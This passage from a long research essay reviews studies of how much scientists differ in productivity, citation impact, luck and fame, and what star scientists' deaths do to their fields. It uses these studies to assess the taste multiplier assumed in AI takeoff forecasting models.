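Going from two patents to one at Xerox gives an exponent of about 2.9, and going from three to one gives about 2.3. Patent counts this small can't show whether the top inventor in a thousand would have 20 or 100 times as many patents as the median inventor.

### Years, co-authors and who counts as a researcher

A productivity ratio based on paper counts depends on the period counted. If two researchers each publish two papers a year, but one stays in research for nine years and the other leaves after one, their career totals are 18 and 2, a ninefold difference. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas didn't know researchers' ages, so their data include people who had just started or were about to retire.

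Differences in career length can make the top of the distribution look much further from the median in career totals than in yearly rates. Suppose yearly rates are lognormal with a factor of 2 per standard deviation, and the number of active years has the same spread and is independent of the rate. The 99.9th percentile is then 8.5 times the median for yearly rates. For career totals, the factor per standard deviation rises to about 2.7, and the 99.9th percentile is about 21 times the median. The yearly rate is the relevant input for takeoff models, since career length isn't what makes an AI useful.

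The measured spread also depends on how joint papers are credited. Full credit counts a paper once for each co-author, while fractional credit divides it equally among them. A professor with 20 five-author papers has 20 papers under full credit and 4 under fractional credit, so she is either ten times or twice as productive as a colleague who wrote two papers alone. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas gave full credit, and the most prolific author in their data had 1,547 papers in physics and materials science in nine years, about one every two days. Some papers in that field had over 3,000 authors.

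When Ruiz-Castillo and Costas recalculated everything with fractional credit, the overall shape of the distributions hardly changed, but the comparison between fields did. Ten papers in chemistry were equivalent to about 31 in astronomy with full credit and about 17 with fractional credit. Kyvik's Norwegian data became slightly more equal when he allowed for co-authors and type of publication. In the adjusted data, 20% of the academics did half of the work instead of 18%, which lowers the estimated ratio at the 99.9th percentile from 17 to between 13 and 14.

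Who counts as a researcher makes a bigger difference than either. Ioannidis and colleagues, whose 2014 figures Ruiz-Castillo and Costas cite, found that 150,608 scientists had published every year from 1996 to 2011, fewer than 1% of the 15.2 million people who had published anything. The median researcher among the 15.2 million wrote a paper or two, while the median among the 150,608 wrote at least 16, so the same top scientist is much closer to the median of the smaller group.

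### Bell curve, lognormal or power law

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged the assumption in management research that people's performance at work follows a bell curve. It compared how well a bell curve and a power law fitted each of 198 samples, which together covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The power law fitted better across industries, types of jobs and measures of performance.

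Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the skew may come from how people measure performance. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can be used to infer the shape of performance itself, one of which is that it reflects what people do and not only the results. Publication counts have an obvious weakness because they include only people who published something. They leave out everyone who tried and failed, and so would leave out the lower half of any bell curve.

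Takeoff models don't assume that research taste follows a bell curve, and paper counts don't fit one either. Lotka's chemists had a mean of 3.3 papers and a median of 1. For the models, it matters whether the top of the distribution is lognormal or heavier, and comparing a bell curve with a power law doesn't answer this. If performance is lognormal, it's so far from a bell curve that the power law can easily fit better. O'Boyle and Aguinis therefore gave good reason to expect very unequal performance, but weaker reason to expect a power law.

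Later researchers in the same field compared several skewed distributions and found that pure power laws fit less well than those whose tails thin out faster. The chemists match this pattern, since only a tenth as many had over 100 papers as the inverse-square formula predicts. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of research on many occupations by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that the differences can be very important but that people often oversell them.

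### What hiring does to the ratio

AI labs hire selectively, and the effect on the ratio depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers and one lab hires the best 1,000.

If ability is lognormal with a factor of 2 per standard deviation, the 99.9th percentile of the whole field is again 8.5 times the median. The lab's median hire is about the 500th best person in the field, 2.58 standard deviations above the field's median. The lab's best person is also the best in the field, at about the 99.999th percentile, or 4.26 standard deviations above the median. They are 1.69 standard deviations apart, so the best person is 2^1.69, or about 3.2, times as good as the median hire. Selective hiring therefore reduces the ratio from 8.5 to 3.2.

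Now suppose that ability follows a power law in which the number of people above a given level falls by three quarters each time the level doubles. The level then rises with the square root of its rarity, so a level that a hundred times fewer people reach is ten times higher. In the whole field, one person in two is above the median and one in a thousand is above the 99.9th percentile, which is 500 times rarer. The ratio between those two levels is therefore √500, or about 22. In the lab, the median hire is one in 200 and the best is one in 100,000, which is also 500 times rarer, so the ratio is again about 22 and stays the same however selective the lab is.

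Lotka's data on chemists allow a rough test. The table shows how the gap between the median and the 99th percentile changes when the sample includes only chemists above a given number of papers. It uses the 99th percentile because the 99.9th would depend on a single person in the smaller groups.

| Chemists included | Number of people | Median papers | Papers at the 99th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
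| All | 6,891 | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| At least 2 papers | 2,900 | 3 | 48 | 16 |
| At least 5 papers | 1,061 | 9 | 68 | 7.6 |
| At least 10 papers | 484 | 16 | 95 | 5.9 |

The ratio fell by a factor of five, as one would expect from a lognormal. Under the inverse-square law it would have stayed between about 50 and 60 in every row. The data cover papers from a century ago, and ten years is short enough to limit how many anyone can write, but the decline still counts against using a single power law for the whole range.

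If the lognormal is roughly right, the 3.7 in the AI Futures Model implies a wider spread across the field than it seems to. For a lab that hired the top 1% of its field to have a ratio of 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile, the field as a whole would need a ratio of about 11. Productivity within such a lab wouldn't be lognormal, either. In the example with a factor of 2, the weakest hire is only 16% worse than the median one, while the best is 3.2 times as good. A modeller who fitted a lognormal to just the lab's median and best researchers would get a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation, when the true factor for the field is 2.

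Real labs don't hire the exact top 1%, because they judge candidates from interviews and past work and miss people who go elsewhere. If a lab's judgement of candidates has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of their true ability, picking the top 1% by that judgement only reduces the ratio from 8.5 to between 6 and 7.

If all AI researchers differed in output as much as the Norwegian academics did, with a ratio of 17, a lab that picked the top 1% perfectly would have a ratio of about 4.7. A lab whose judgement had a correlation of 0.5 would have a ratio of about 12. Both are higher than 3.7, but they are ratios of publications, not of taste.

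## Separating skill from volume, luck and reputation

Some papers are worth far more than others, and researchers usually measure this by counting how many later papers cite each one. This measure is crude, since people also cite papers out of habit or because everyone else does. But citation counts exist for millions of papers, and studies have used them to estimate how much of a scientist's success comes from doing better work and how much from publishing more, being lucky or being famous.

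### Hits and misses by the same author

A few papers get most of the citations. Of the 783,339 papers in *How Popular is Your Paper?*, 47% had no citations and 81% had ten or fewer, while 64 had more than a thousand each. *The skewness of science* (Seglen, 1992) found the same pattern within single journals, where 15% of the articles get half of the citations and the more cited half get nearly 90%. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, each standard deviation multiplies an article's citations by about 2.8, and the most cited article in a thousand gets about 25 times as many as the median one.

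Seglen found that one author's own articles were also cited very unequally, and that the records of different authors overlapped a great deal. Strong scientists write many papers that few people cite, while weaker scientists occasionally write a highly cited paper. This suggests that the inequality does not come only from good scientists writing the good articles. Seglen thought even citations to individual articles were unsuitable for judging a scientist.

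### The equal-odds rule

If hits are partly a matter of luck, someone who writes more papers has more chances to get one. The psychologist Dean Simonton's equal-odds rule says that the share of a scientist's papers that are important stays about the same no matter how many she writes. The Sarnecka Lab (2017) explains the reasoning on its blog by comparing ideas to genetic mutations, which arise more or less at random and survive if they are good.

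If the rule held exactly, the most prolific physicist in a department would have the most hits without being any better than her colleagues at choosing projects. A lab full of copies of her would run more experiments, but the median-to-top ratio for taste would be 1.

The rule is that prolific scientists have the same hit rate as everyone else, and that a scientist's hit rate stays the same throughout her career. If one scientist has a hit in every five papers all her life and another has one in every twenty, the second claim is true but the first is false. Takeoff models can only use human differences in taste if the first claim is false.

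Luck makes this claim hard to test. If one paper in ten is a hit for everybody, scientists with 100 papers each will average 10 hits, but chance alone will give some of them 5 and others 15. Hit rates differ between people only if the hit counts vary more than this. In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test that works on the summary figures in older studies. They also point out that much less variation than expected by chance is evidence against the rule too.

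In 2016 Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested both claims on physicists in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They started with the 236,884 people who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010 and kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, had at least ten papers and had never gone more than five years without one. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it got from other *Physical Review* papers in its first ten years.

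The claim about time held up well. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of her papers, so for someone with 50 papers, each had a 2% chance of being the most cited. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won his for work he did after Yale had made him retire. Physicists tend to write their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they write most of their papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the ages at which the most cited papers appeared barely changed.

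A model in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write did not fit the data. Sinatra and colleagues simulated careers in which everyone's papers drew their citations from the same pool. The simulation got the timing of the best papers right, but it gave the wrong relationship between how many papers someone wrote and how many citations their best one got. It also couldn't explain why the most cited papers came from people whose other papers were well cited too.

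Prolific physicists' papers were cited slightly more on average. In the fit, writing twice as many papers as a colleague goes with about 20% more citations per paper. The equal-odds rule is therefore a decent approximation when comparing prolific with unprolific scientists, even though scientists who write the same number of papers can differ a lot in citations per paper.

### A random draw times a personal factor

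To measure these differences, Sinatra and colleagues modelled each paper's citations as the product of two numbers:

impact = p × Q

The first number, p, is the project's potential. Every scientist draws it from the same lognormal distribution, with a new draw for each paper. The second, Q, is specific to the scientist and stays constant throughout her career. In this model, a hit requires a good draw of p, but a scientist with a high Q needs less luck to produce one.

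The estimate of log Q is the average logarithm of a scientist's citation counts minus the average logarithm of p. Suppose a physicist has written three papers, with 2, 10 and 50 citations. Their geometric mean is 10 and a typical p is about 2.5, so her Q is about 4. One big success changes Q little for a scientist with many papers. If she had 30, multiplying the citations of the best one by ten would raise her Q by only 8%.

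Three physicists in the data with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. A project that would have earned the third physicist 10 citations would have earned the first about 67.

The variance of the natural logarithm was 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, so the standard deviation of ln Q is 0.46. A physicist at the 99.9th percentile, 3.09 standard deviations up, has e^(3.09 × 0.46), or about 4.1, times the median Q. (One figure caption in the article labels 0.46 as the variance, which would make the ratio about 8, but the other fitted values show that it is the standard deviation.) The physicist with a Q of 9.99 has about four times the median, and a lognormal with this spread predicts about four of the 2,887 at or above her level.

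The same fit gives the spread in the number of papers, which shows how much of the gap between these physicists comes from volume.

| What one compares | 99.9th percentile divided by median |
|---|---|
| Total citations, with average luck | about 14 |
| Number of papers | about 5.9 |
| Citations per paper (Q) | about 4.1 |

The ratio of 14 is less than 5.9 × 4.1 because the most prolific physicist usually isn't the one with the highest Q. Removing the effect of volume reduces the ratio from 14 to 4.1. The ratios for paper counts alone were about 600 under Lotka's law, 80 for the chemists Lotka actually counted and 17 for Norwegian academics. The physicists' paper-count ratio of 5.9 is lower than all of these, probably because everyone in the sample had kept publishing for 20 years.

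A ratio of 4.1 is close to the 3.7 that the AI Futures Model assumes for taste. It is the best support for that figure so far, because it comes from thousands of careers rather than a few people's guesses. But it measures citations per paper, and a paper with ten times the citations may not have contributed ten times the progress. The ratio falls to about 2 if a paper's value rises with the square root of its citations, and grows to more than 8 if value rises with citations to the power 1.5. Nobody knows the right exponent, and it may well differ between a published physics paper and an experiment inside an AI lab.

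The model also assumes that Q never changes. Sinatra and colleagues checked this for the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers by calculating Q separately for the first and second halves of their work. For 95% of them, the two values differed by no more than chance would produce. This is a little surprising if Q is mostly judgement, which one would expect to improve with experience.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), which shares three authors with the earlier study, loosened this assumption. In its model, a person's typical impact rises to a higher level for part of their career, a temporary increase in Q. For takeoff models, this would mean that a career average understates what the best researchers can do at their peak. People can't choose to stay in a hot streak, but a company with an AI as good as a researcher in one could presumably keep running it.

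### How much of the difference is luck

In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2020) applied the same model to 28 kinds of career, including scientists, film directors, musicians and novelists. They defined luck's share as the variance of log p divided by the total variance of log impact. A share of 0 would mean that the creator alone determines how well each work does, and a share of 1 would mean that all creators are equally good and works differ only by chance. The shares were all between 0.50 and 0.55. The share for theoretical computer science, the closest of their fields to AI research, was 0.517.

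Among the 2,887 physicists, however, luck's share is 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.21), or 0.82. Janosov and colleagues' fit for physics gives about 0.54. The two analyses use the same model, and Sinatra worked on both, so the difference must come from the data or how it was processed. The 2016 analysis counted only citations from *Physical Review* papers. The later one used the much larger Web of Science database, included anyone with at least ten papers, and rescaled the impact scores so that fields had comparable ranges.

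Janosov and colleagues list the fitted spread of Q for each field in the 2019 preprint of their paper. The spread for physics implies that a physicist at the 99.9th percentile has 6.8 times the median Q, compared with 4.1 in the earlier analysis. The implied ratio for theoretical computer science is 7.5. Across the sciences, the ratios range from 6.6 to 8.1, excluding psychology, where the fit looks very different.

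The entries in that table reproduce the published luck share of 0.517 only if they are variances, although the column headings use the symbol for a standard deviation. If the entry for theoretical computer science, 0.426, were a standard deviation, the ratio would be smaller, at 3.7, the same as the AI Futures Model's figure. With the entries read as variances, the evidence on impact per paper supports a ratio somewhere between 4 and 8.

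Luck also matters much less over a career than in a single paper, because good and bad draws tend to cancel out. The median physicist in the 2016 data wrote about 28 papers. When impact is averaged over 28 papers, luck's share of the variance between people falls from 82% to about 14%. The table shows what an observer would conclude about the same physicists from each person's average log impact over different numbers of papers, without correcting for luck.

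| Papers per person | Apparent ratio of 99.9th percentile to median |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 28 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 4.1 |

This matters for the surveys behind the takeoff models. An engineer at an AI company may have seen a colleague finish only five substantial projects. If AI projects are as unpredictable as physics papers, and she takes the results at face value, she will think the best colleague in a thousand is 7 times as good as the median one when the true ratio is about 4. People probably make some allowance for luck, and they also see how their colleagues reason, which papers don't reveal. But any luck they don't allow for makes the spread look wider.

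### Fame

Q could itself be the result of luck that compounds. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that small early differences between scientists grow over time, and called this the Matthew effect. A famous scientist gets more credit for a paper than an unknown one would get for an equally good paper. She also gets more money, better students and better equipment, which let her write better papers. Merton used the French Academy to show how arbitrary fame can be. It has only 40 seats, so someone just as good as its members can miss out and end up with far less prestige.

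Simkin disputed the split between talent and luck in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020). *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes a model in which quality plays no part. In the model, a scientist writing a paper picks a few papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. Papers that already have many citations appear in more reference lists, so more people copy them, and some become famous by chance. This simple version doesn't fit the physicists' careers, but according to the article, an upgraded version could produce the pattern that Sinatra and colleagues attributed to talent.

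The stability of Q is some evidence that fame and funding don't do much to raise citations. Most successful scientists become better known and better funded as they get older, so if these mattered much, Q should rise over a career, and it doesn't. However, this doesn't rule out an advantage that someone gets at the start and keeps, such as a doctorate from a famous group.

*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) measured the effect of fame more directly. It tracked citations to articles that biomedical scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them as investigators, a great honour given to only a few. The quality of these articles couldn't have changed, so any extra citations must come from the author's new status or from something else that happened at the same time. To account for the second possibility, the study matched each article with a very similar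 one by a close contender who wasn't appointed.

The appointment raised citations, but the effect was small and soon faded. It looked considerably larger when Azoulay and colleagues controlled only for the quality of the scientists and not for the quality of each article. Studies that compare famous and obscure scientists without matching their papers therefore probably exaggerate how much fame raises citations.

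Even a small effect of fame is worth subtracting. If fame gives the physicist at the 99.9th percentile 20% more citations per paper than her work deserves and gives the median physicist no extra citations, the ratio of 4.1 falls to 3.4. If it gives her 50% more, the ratio falls to 2.7. Azoulay and colleagues' result makes the 20% case more believable than the 50% one, but their study measured one step up in status for people who were already successful, and the gap in status between the most famous physicist and a typical one is much larger.

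The boost was also larger for articles that appeared in less prestigious journals, covered new areas of research or combined several fields, and for winners who had been less well known. In MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, Azoulay said the effect was stronger when there was more reason to be uncertain about the science or the scientist. AI is a young field, and many of its papers circulate before peer review, so fame could matter more there than in biomedicine.

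A study by Simcoe and Waguespack that Azoulay and colleagues describe also suggests that names can matter a lot when readers choose what to look at. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which takes proposals for internet standards from engineers, sometimes shortened the list of authors in its announcements to "et al.", which hid some names more or less at random. Fewer people downloaded a proposal when the hidden name belonged to a prominent author than when it belonged to an obscure one.

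None of this measures Merton's other route, through resources. Azoulay and colleagues deliberately excluded it by using only articles published before the appointment. In an AI lab it may be the more important route, because chips are scarce and managers give more of them to people whose last project worked. Suppose two researchers are equally good, but one gets lucky with her first project and receives three times as many chips for the next. She can test her idea at a larger scale and get a more convincing result, and after a few such rounds her record will look much better than his. Takeoff models need the ratio between researchers with the same number of chips, and neither Q nor the study of appointments provides it.

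### What Q still mixes together

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of a project drawn at random. Read literally, Q is skill at execution, and everyone in the model is equally good at choosing projects. But the data contain only the product of Q and p, the project's potential, so a scientist who finds projects twice as promising has the same Q as one who carries out ordinary projects twice as well.

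Better choices could in principle account for the whole range. If a physicist could see each project's potential in advance and always took the best of nine random ones, her median impact would be about 4 times that of someone who took the first project that came along. The early takeoff draft *Pseudocode for the model* represents taste this way.

A physicist who chose projects this way would also have more consistent results, because the best of nine draws varies only about 60% as much on the log scale as a single draw. But when Sinatra and colleagues divided each scientist's citations by that scientist's Q, the distributions for high-Q and low-Q scientists fell on the same curve. The best physicists' papers were cited more, but their citations were as unpredictable as everyone else's. These physicists therefore seem unlikely to owe most of their advantage to picking the best projects from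 a common pool. They might carry out every project better, or work in an area where all the projects are better, which would be a kind of taste that the draft leaves out.

Q also leaves out the part of taste that affects the number of papers. Suppose two physicists start 20 projects each. One gives up on bad ideas early and publishes 15 papers, while the other publishes 10. If their papers get the same number of citations on average, they have the same Q, but the first got 1.5 times as many papers from the same number of projects. The right correction for volume therefore lies between the 4.1, which removes all differences in volume, and the 14, which removes none.

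Collaborators also contribute to a scientist's success. Sinatra and colleagues repeated the analysis with a formula that divides credit for each paper among its authors, and the model still fitted, with slightly different numbers. They also found that leaving out any one collaborator hardly changed a scientist's Q. But a physicist in an excellent department has many excellent collaborators, and leaving out one of them doesn't show what she would have done in an ordinary department.

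Working in a large or fast-growing field or subfield also raises everyone's Q, because their papers have more potential readers. Sinatra and colleagues list the size of the research community among the influences whose effect on Q they don't know, along with the quality of a scientist's education and institution, her gender and her publishing habits. They looked for a simple explanation of why Q differs between scientists and didn't find one, and they think there are probably several causes.

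If these influences are independent, their variances on the log scale add up. For the AI Futures Model's ratio of 3.7 to be right, taste would need a variance of 0.18. Among the 2,887 physicists, the variance of log Q was 0.21, so taste would have to account for 85% of it, leaving 15% for execution, collaborators, institutions, field and fame. In Janosov and colleagues' fit for theoretical computer science, the variance was 0.43, so taste would have to account for only 42%. If taste accounts for half the variance, its ratio is 2.7 using the physics estimate and 4.2 using the computer science estimate.

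## What a field loses when a star scientist dies

A physicist whose papers get four times as many citations as the median physicist's may not have advanced physics four times as much. If somebody else would have made each of her discoveries a year later, she only brought them forward by a year. Measuring directly how much she added would require rerunning the history of physics without her. Economists have come closest by studying what happens after a leading scientist dies unexpectedly.

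### Why a death is informative

Good scientists choose promising fields and good colleagues, so a star may have joined a field because it was already growing fast. Comparing fields with and without stars therefore wouldn't show how much a star contributes. A fatal accident removes a star at a time unrelated to how the field is doing, so economists can treat it almost like a random experiment.

But the output of the people she leaves behind would have changed even if she had lived. Scientists publish more at some ages than at others, old collaborations fade, and the number of journals grows. Economists therefore match each of the star's co-authors with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator is still alive, and compare how much the two groups' output changes. This method is called difference in differences. Suppose the star's co-authors go from 10 papers a year to 8 after her death,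 while the matched scientists go from 10 to 9. Her death then reduced her co-authors' output by 1 paper a year, or 11% of the 9 they would otherwise have written.

The method assumes that the timing of the death is unrelated to the state of the field. This is more plausible for a sudden death than for a long illness, during which a star can choose successors and hand over projects. The method also assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the star had lived, but economists can check only whether they did so before the death. Finally, the death must not affect the comparison group, as it might if the matched scientists also worked with the star's co-authors.

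### What co-authors lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; final version 2010) applied this method to American medical research. It started from 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the workforce, who each met at least one of seven criteria, such as very large grants, very many citations, membership of the National Academy of Sciences or an early-career prize. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. On average, these 112 stars died at 57 and had published about 140 papers.

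The 112 stars had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools, an average of 47 each. Azoulay and colleagues found a match for 96% of them. They then counted every co-author's yearly papers, giving more weight to those in more highly cited journals.

After a star's death, her co-authors' output fell by 8.2% compared with that of the matched scientists. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 13%. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was 5.3%. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and output didn't recover afterwards. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues gave the matched scientists' living collaborators made-up dates of death and found no effect. The estimate shrank as they revised the study. A 2007 draft of *Superstar Extinction*, which covered 137 stars, reported a fall of 8 to 18%.

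Most of these co-authors weren't in the middle of a project with the star when she died. On average they had written fewer than three papers with her, out of about 88 in total, and the last was nine years old. They lost more than the papers they might have written with her, so she must have helped them in some other way, or somebody else must have stopped helping them after she died.

To find out which, Azoulay and colleagues compared different groups of co-authors. The table converts their estimates into percentage losses.

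| Feature of the co-author or star | Loss for co-authors with it | Loss for co-authors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Research topics overlapped closely with the star's | 17% | 6% |
| Star was among the most cited | 11% | 3% |
| Star was among the best funded | 9% | 7% |
| Ten or more papers with the star, rather than one or two | 10% | 7% |
| Worked at the same institution as the star | 5% | 9% |
| Had trained under the star | 3% | 8% |

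Azoulay and colleagues concluded that a star's co-authors lost a source of ideas when she died. The largest losses were among people who worked on the same questions as a highly cited star. If her technical skills had been the main loss, the co-authors who worked with her most would have lost much more than the rest, but they lost only slightly more. The number of papers that close collaborators wrote without her even rose by about 6%, though this estimate is imprecise. Her influence over money doesn't seem to have been the main loss either, since the best-funded stars didn't leave the largest gap, and it made no clear difference whether the star had sat on the panels that award government grants.

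Azoulay and colleagues rightly call their case circumstantial. Only the difference for overlapping topics is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only barely. (The article's text gives the loss for that group as 12.2%, but the estimates in its table imply about 17%.) The difference for highly cited stars is significant only at the 10% level. They also couldn't rule out that stars had helped their co-authors get papers past journal editors.

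If they are right about ideas, a star's taste helps her colleagues as well as her own projects. A scientist's Q is estimated from citations to her own papers, so it leaves out this help. A 5.3% loss across 47 co-authors adds up to the output of about 2.5 average co-authors. That is probably an overestimate, since a lost paper that several of them would have written together is counted several times. Even so, the average star had published only about 1.6 times as many papers as the average co-author, so the help she gave others may have been worth as much as her own work.

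### What happens to the field

The study of co-authors leaves out everyone who never worked with the star, and those people may have filled the gap. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at what happened to the stars' fields as a whole. Their larger sample was 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Of these, 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness.

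They defined the fields very narrowly. In the life sciences the head of the lab is usually the last author on a paper, so they took every paper on which the star was last author in the five years before she died. For each paper, an algorithm found the papers most similar in topic in PubMed, the main database of medical research. Ira Herskowitz, for example, was a yeast biologist who died in 2003. For his 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 similar papers, which made up one subfield. He was last author on 12 papers in his last five years, so he had 12 subfields.

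The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them, and Azoulay and colleagues matched these with 31,142 subfields of stars who hadn't died. By the year of the star's death, the average subfield contained about 76 papers, not counting her own, and her past co-authors had written about 11% of them.

After the death, the number of papers by her co-authors in the subfield fell by 20.7%, much more than the 8.2% in the earlier study, which counted co-authors' papers on all topics. The samples differ, but co-authors probably also moved some of their work to other subjects.

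Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. There were about eight times as many of these to begin with, so the increase more than made up for the co-authors' decline. It was gradual, and took around five years to fully offset that decline. The total rose by 5.2%, though the confidence interval runs from about −1% to 11%.

The newcomers' papers were also unusually good, judging by citations. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper's citation count against those of all medical papers from the same year.

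| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows could easily be chance, but the increases above the 75th percentile are too large to be chance. Most of the increase came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, though very few were beginners. They worked on the subfield's main questions, but the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield and drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

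Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in her own field. Hardly any of the stars were in a position to keep them out directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on grant panels and only three edited journals. Papers by outsiders rose by 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median star, compared with 4% after the death of a less cited one.

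After a highly cited star died, her collaborators could still make her subfield unattractive to outsiders. Outsiders' papers rose by 14% when few of her collaborators sat on grant panels, but seem to have fallen when many did. The rise was 22% in subfields with loosely related papers and 7% in those where everyone worked on nearly the same thing. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, since the subfields being compared may differ in other ways and several of the differences could be due to chance.

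The study doesn't show that science was better off without these people. An earlier working-paper version came close to that conclusion, stating that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but the 2019 article is more careful. When Azoulay and colleagues counted everything the newcomers published, they found no increase. The newcomers' papers in the dead star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The subfield therefore recovered partly at the expense of other subfields, and science as a whole had one fewer productive person. The largest increases were also in subfields where the star's work was already losing momentum, so they are little evidence of what she had contributed at her best.

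### Dismissed professors and dead inventors

The economist Fabian Waldinger studied a different sudden loss of scientists, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists from German universities after it came to power in 1933. Mathematics lost about 18% of its professors within two years, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Some departments lost several of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the research of those who stayed.

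*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2011) uses data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed were no less productive after losing colleagues, even outstanding ones. This agrees with the American finding that co-authors at the star's own institution lost no more than co-authors elsewhere. In an early version of the paper, Waldinger also found that professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors. Working near a great scientist apparently does little for an established professor, but having written papers with one does more.

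PhD students depended on their departments much more. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in a mathematics department's quality made its students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become full professors, and 16 points more likely to have their work cited. Students who lost a highly cited supervisor suffered most. *Superstar Extinction* couldn't have detected this effect on students, because it covered only people who already had faculty jobs and excluded former students who had finished training less than five years before. It did find that older co-authors lost less, and that those more than 25 years into their careers lost nothing measurable.

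One explanation is that students learn taste from their supervisors, but supervisors also provide time, contacts and recommendations, and Waldinger's figures don't separate these. The result for professors is hard to interpret because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that those who knew more of the early emigrants were more likely to get out themselves. A mathematician who moved to America could keep publishing, and his former colleagues in Germany could in principle read his papers. The dismissals therefore show the effect of losing a nearby colleague, which may be much smaller than the effect of losing his ideas.

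Industry may be closer to an AI lab than universities are. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked tax records to patents for all American inventors from 1996 to 2012 and studied the co-inventors of those who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, these co-inventors earned 4% less and had 15% fewer patents, with each patent weighted by its citations from later ones.

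Most of the inventors who died were not stars, yet their co-inventors' output fell by a larger percentage than that of elite scientists' co-authors. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one weights patents by the citations they receive and the other weights papers by their journals' citations. Still, the result is awkward for Azoulay and colleagues, who expected the deaths of ordinary scientists to have much smaller effects because the deaths of the less cited stars in their sample had smaller effects.

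The two studies also differ on who loses. Jaravel and colleagues found that the effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other with experience. They ruled out the explanation that the dead inventor had passed knowledge down to weaker colleagues. In the medical study, people who had worked closely with the star lost hardly more than people who had written one paper with her.

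Both could be right about their own settings. A professor of medicine usually runs her own lab and meets a distant co-author through papers and conferences, so she mostly gets ideas from him. Inventors in a company work side by side on the same product for years. If a team at an AI company loses its best researcher and slows down, some of the slowdown probably comes from having to learn to work with somebody new, which would also happen if it lost an average researcher. An estimate of her taste based on the whole slowdown would therefore be too high.

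### How this could lower a taste multiplier

In the average field that Ruiz-Castillo and Costas studied, about 6% of authors wrote 35% of the articles. But when a subfield loses one of its most prolific authors, other people write enough to replace a large part of what is missing. Suppose a star writes 8 papers for every 100 that others write in her subfield. If the others' total rises by 5% after her death, as it did in the average subfield, they replace 5 of her 8 papers, and the subfield loses 3.

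A researcher can have an impressive record because she picks the best projects before anyone else does. If so, somebody else picks them when she dies. A lab full of people like her would find more of the good projects at once, but it would run out of them sooner, and several people might want the same one. The multiplier would then be smaller than the ratio of her record to the median.

The newcomers' success also gives a reason to doubt that a star's record reflects only her own ability. The newcomers were not stars in the subfield, and many had never published there, but their papers were disproportionately among the most cited. If a star's presence keeps other able people away from a rich area, she gets more of its discoveries than her ability alone would give her. In Sinatra and colleagues' estimates of Q for physicists, someone at the 99.9th percentile gets 4.1 times as many citations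 per paper as the median physicist. If a quarter of that lead, measured in logarithms, came from other people's reluctance to compete, the ratio due to the physicist's own work would be 4.1^0.75, or about 2.9. The quarter is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true fraction.

The same result bears on the penalty that Kokotajlo and Lifland apply to a lab staffed by copies of one researcher, who would share her blind spots. A subfield dominated by a star is a mild version of such a lab. After the star died, work by people with different ideas grew most at the very top of the citation ranking. This supports having a penalty but doesn't help much in estimating its size, because the newcomers gave up other work to enter the subfield.

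### Why the effect may be small

None of these studies measured what happens when everybody is as good as the star. Losing one person out of many has a small effect on a field's total output, even if she is far better than the rest.

The earlier hypothetical lab of ten researchers shows how large the difference can be. It would be 2.5 times as fast if everyone were as good as its best researcher. If she dies instead and the other nine divide her chips, the lab's progress falls 17%, from 12 units a year to 10. In a lab of a thousand with the same spread, the best person scores about 8.5 and the average is about 1.3. Her death would reduce that lab's progress by only 0.6%, while a lab of people like her would be almost seven times as fast.

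| Size of lab | Loss if the best researcher dies | Speed if everyone were as good as her |
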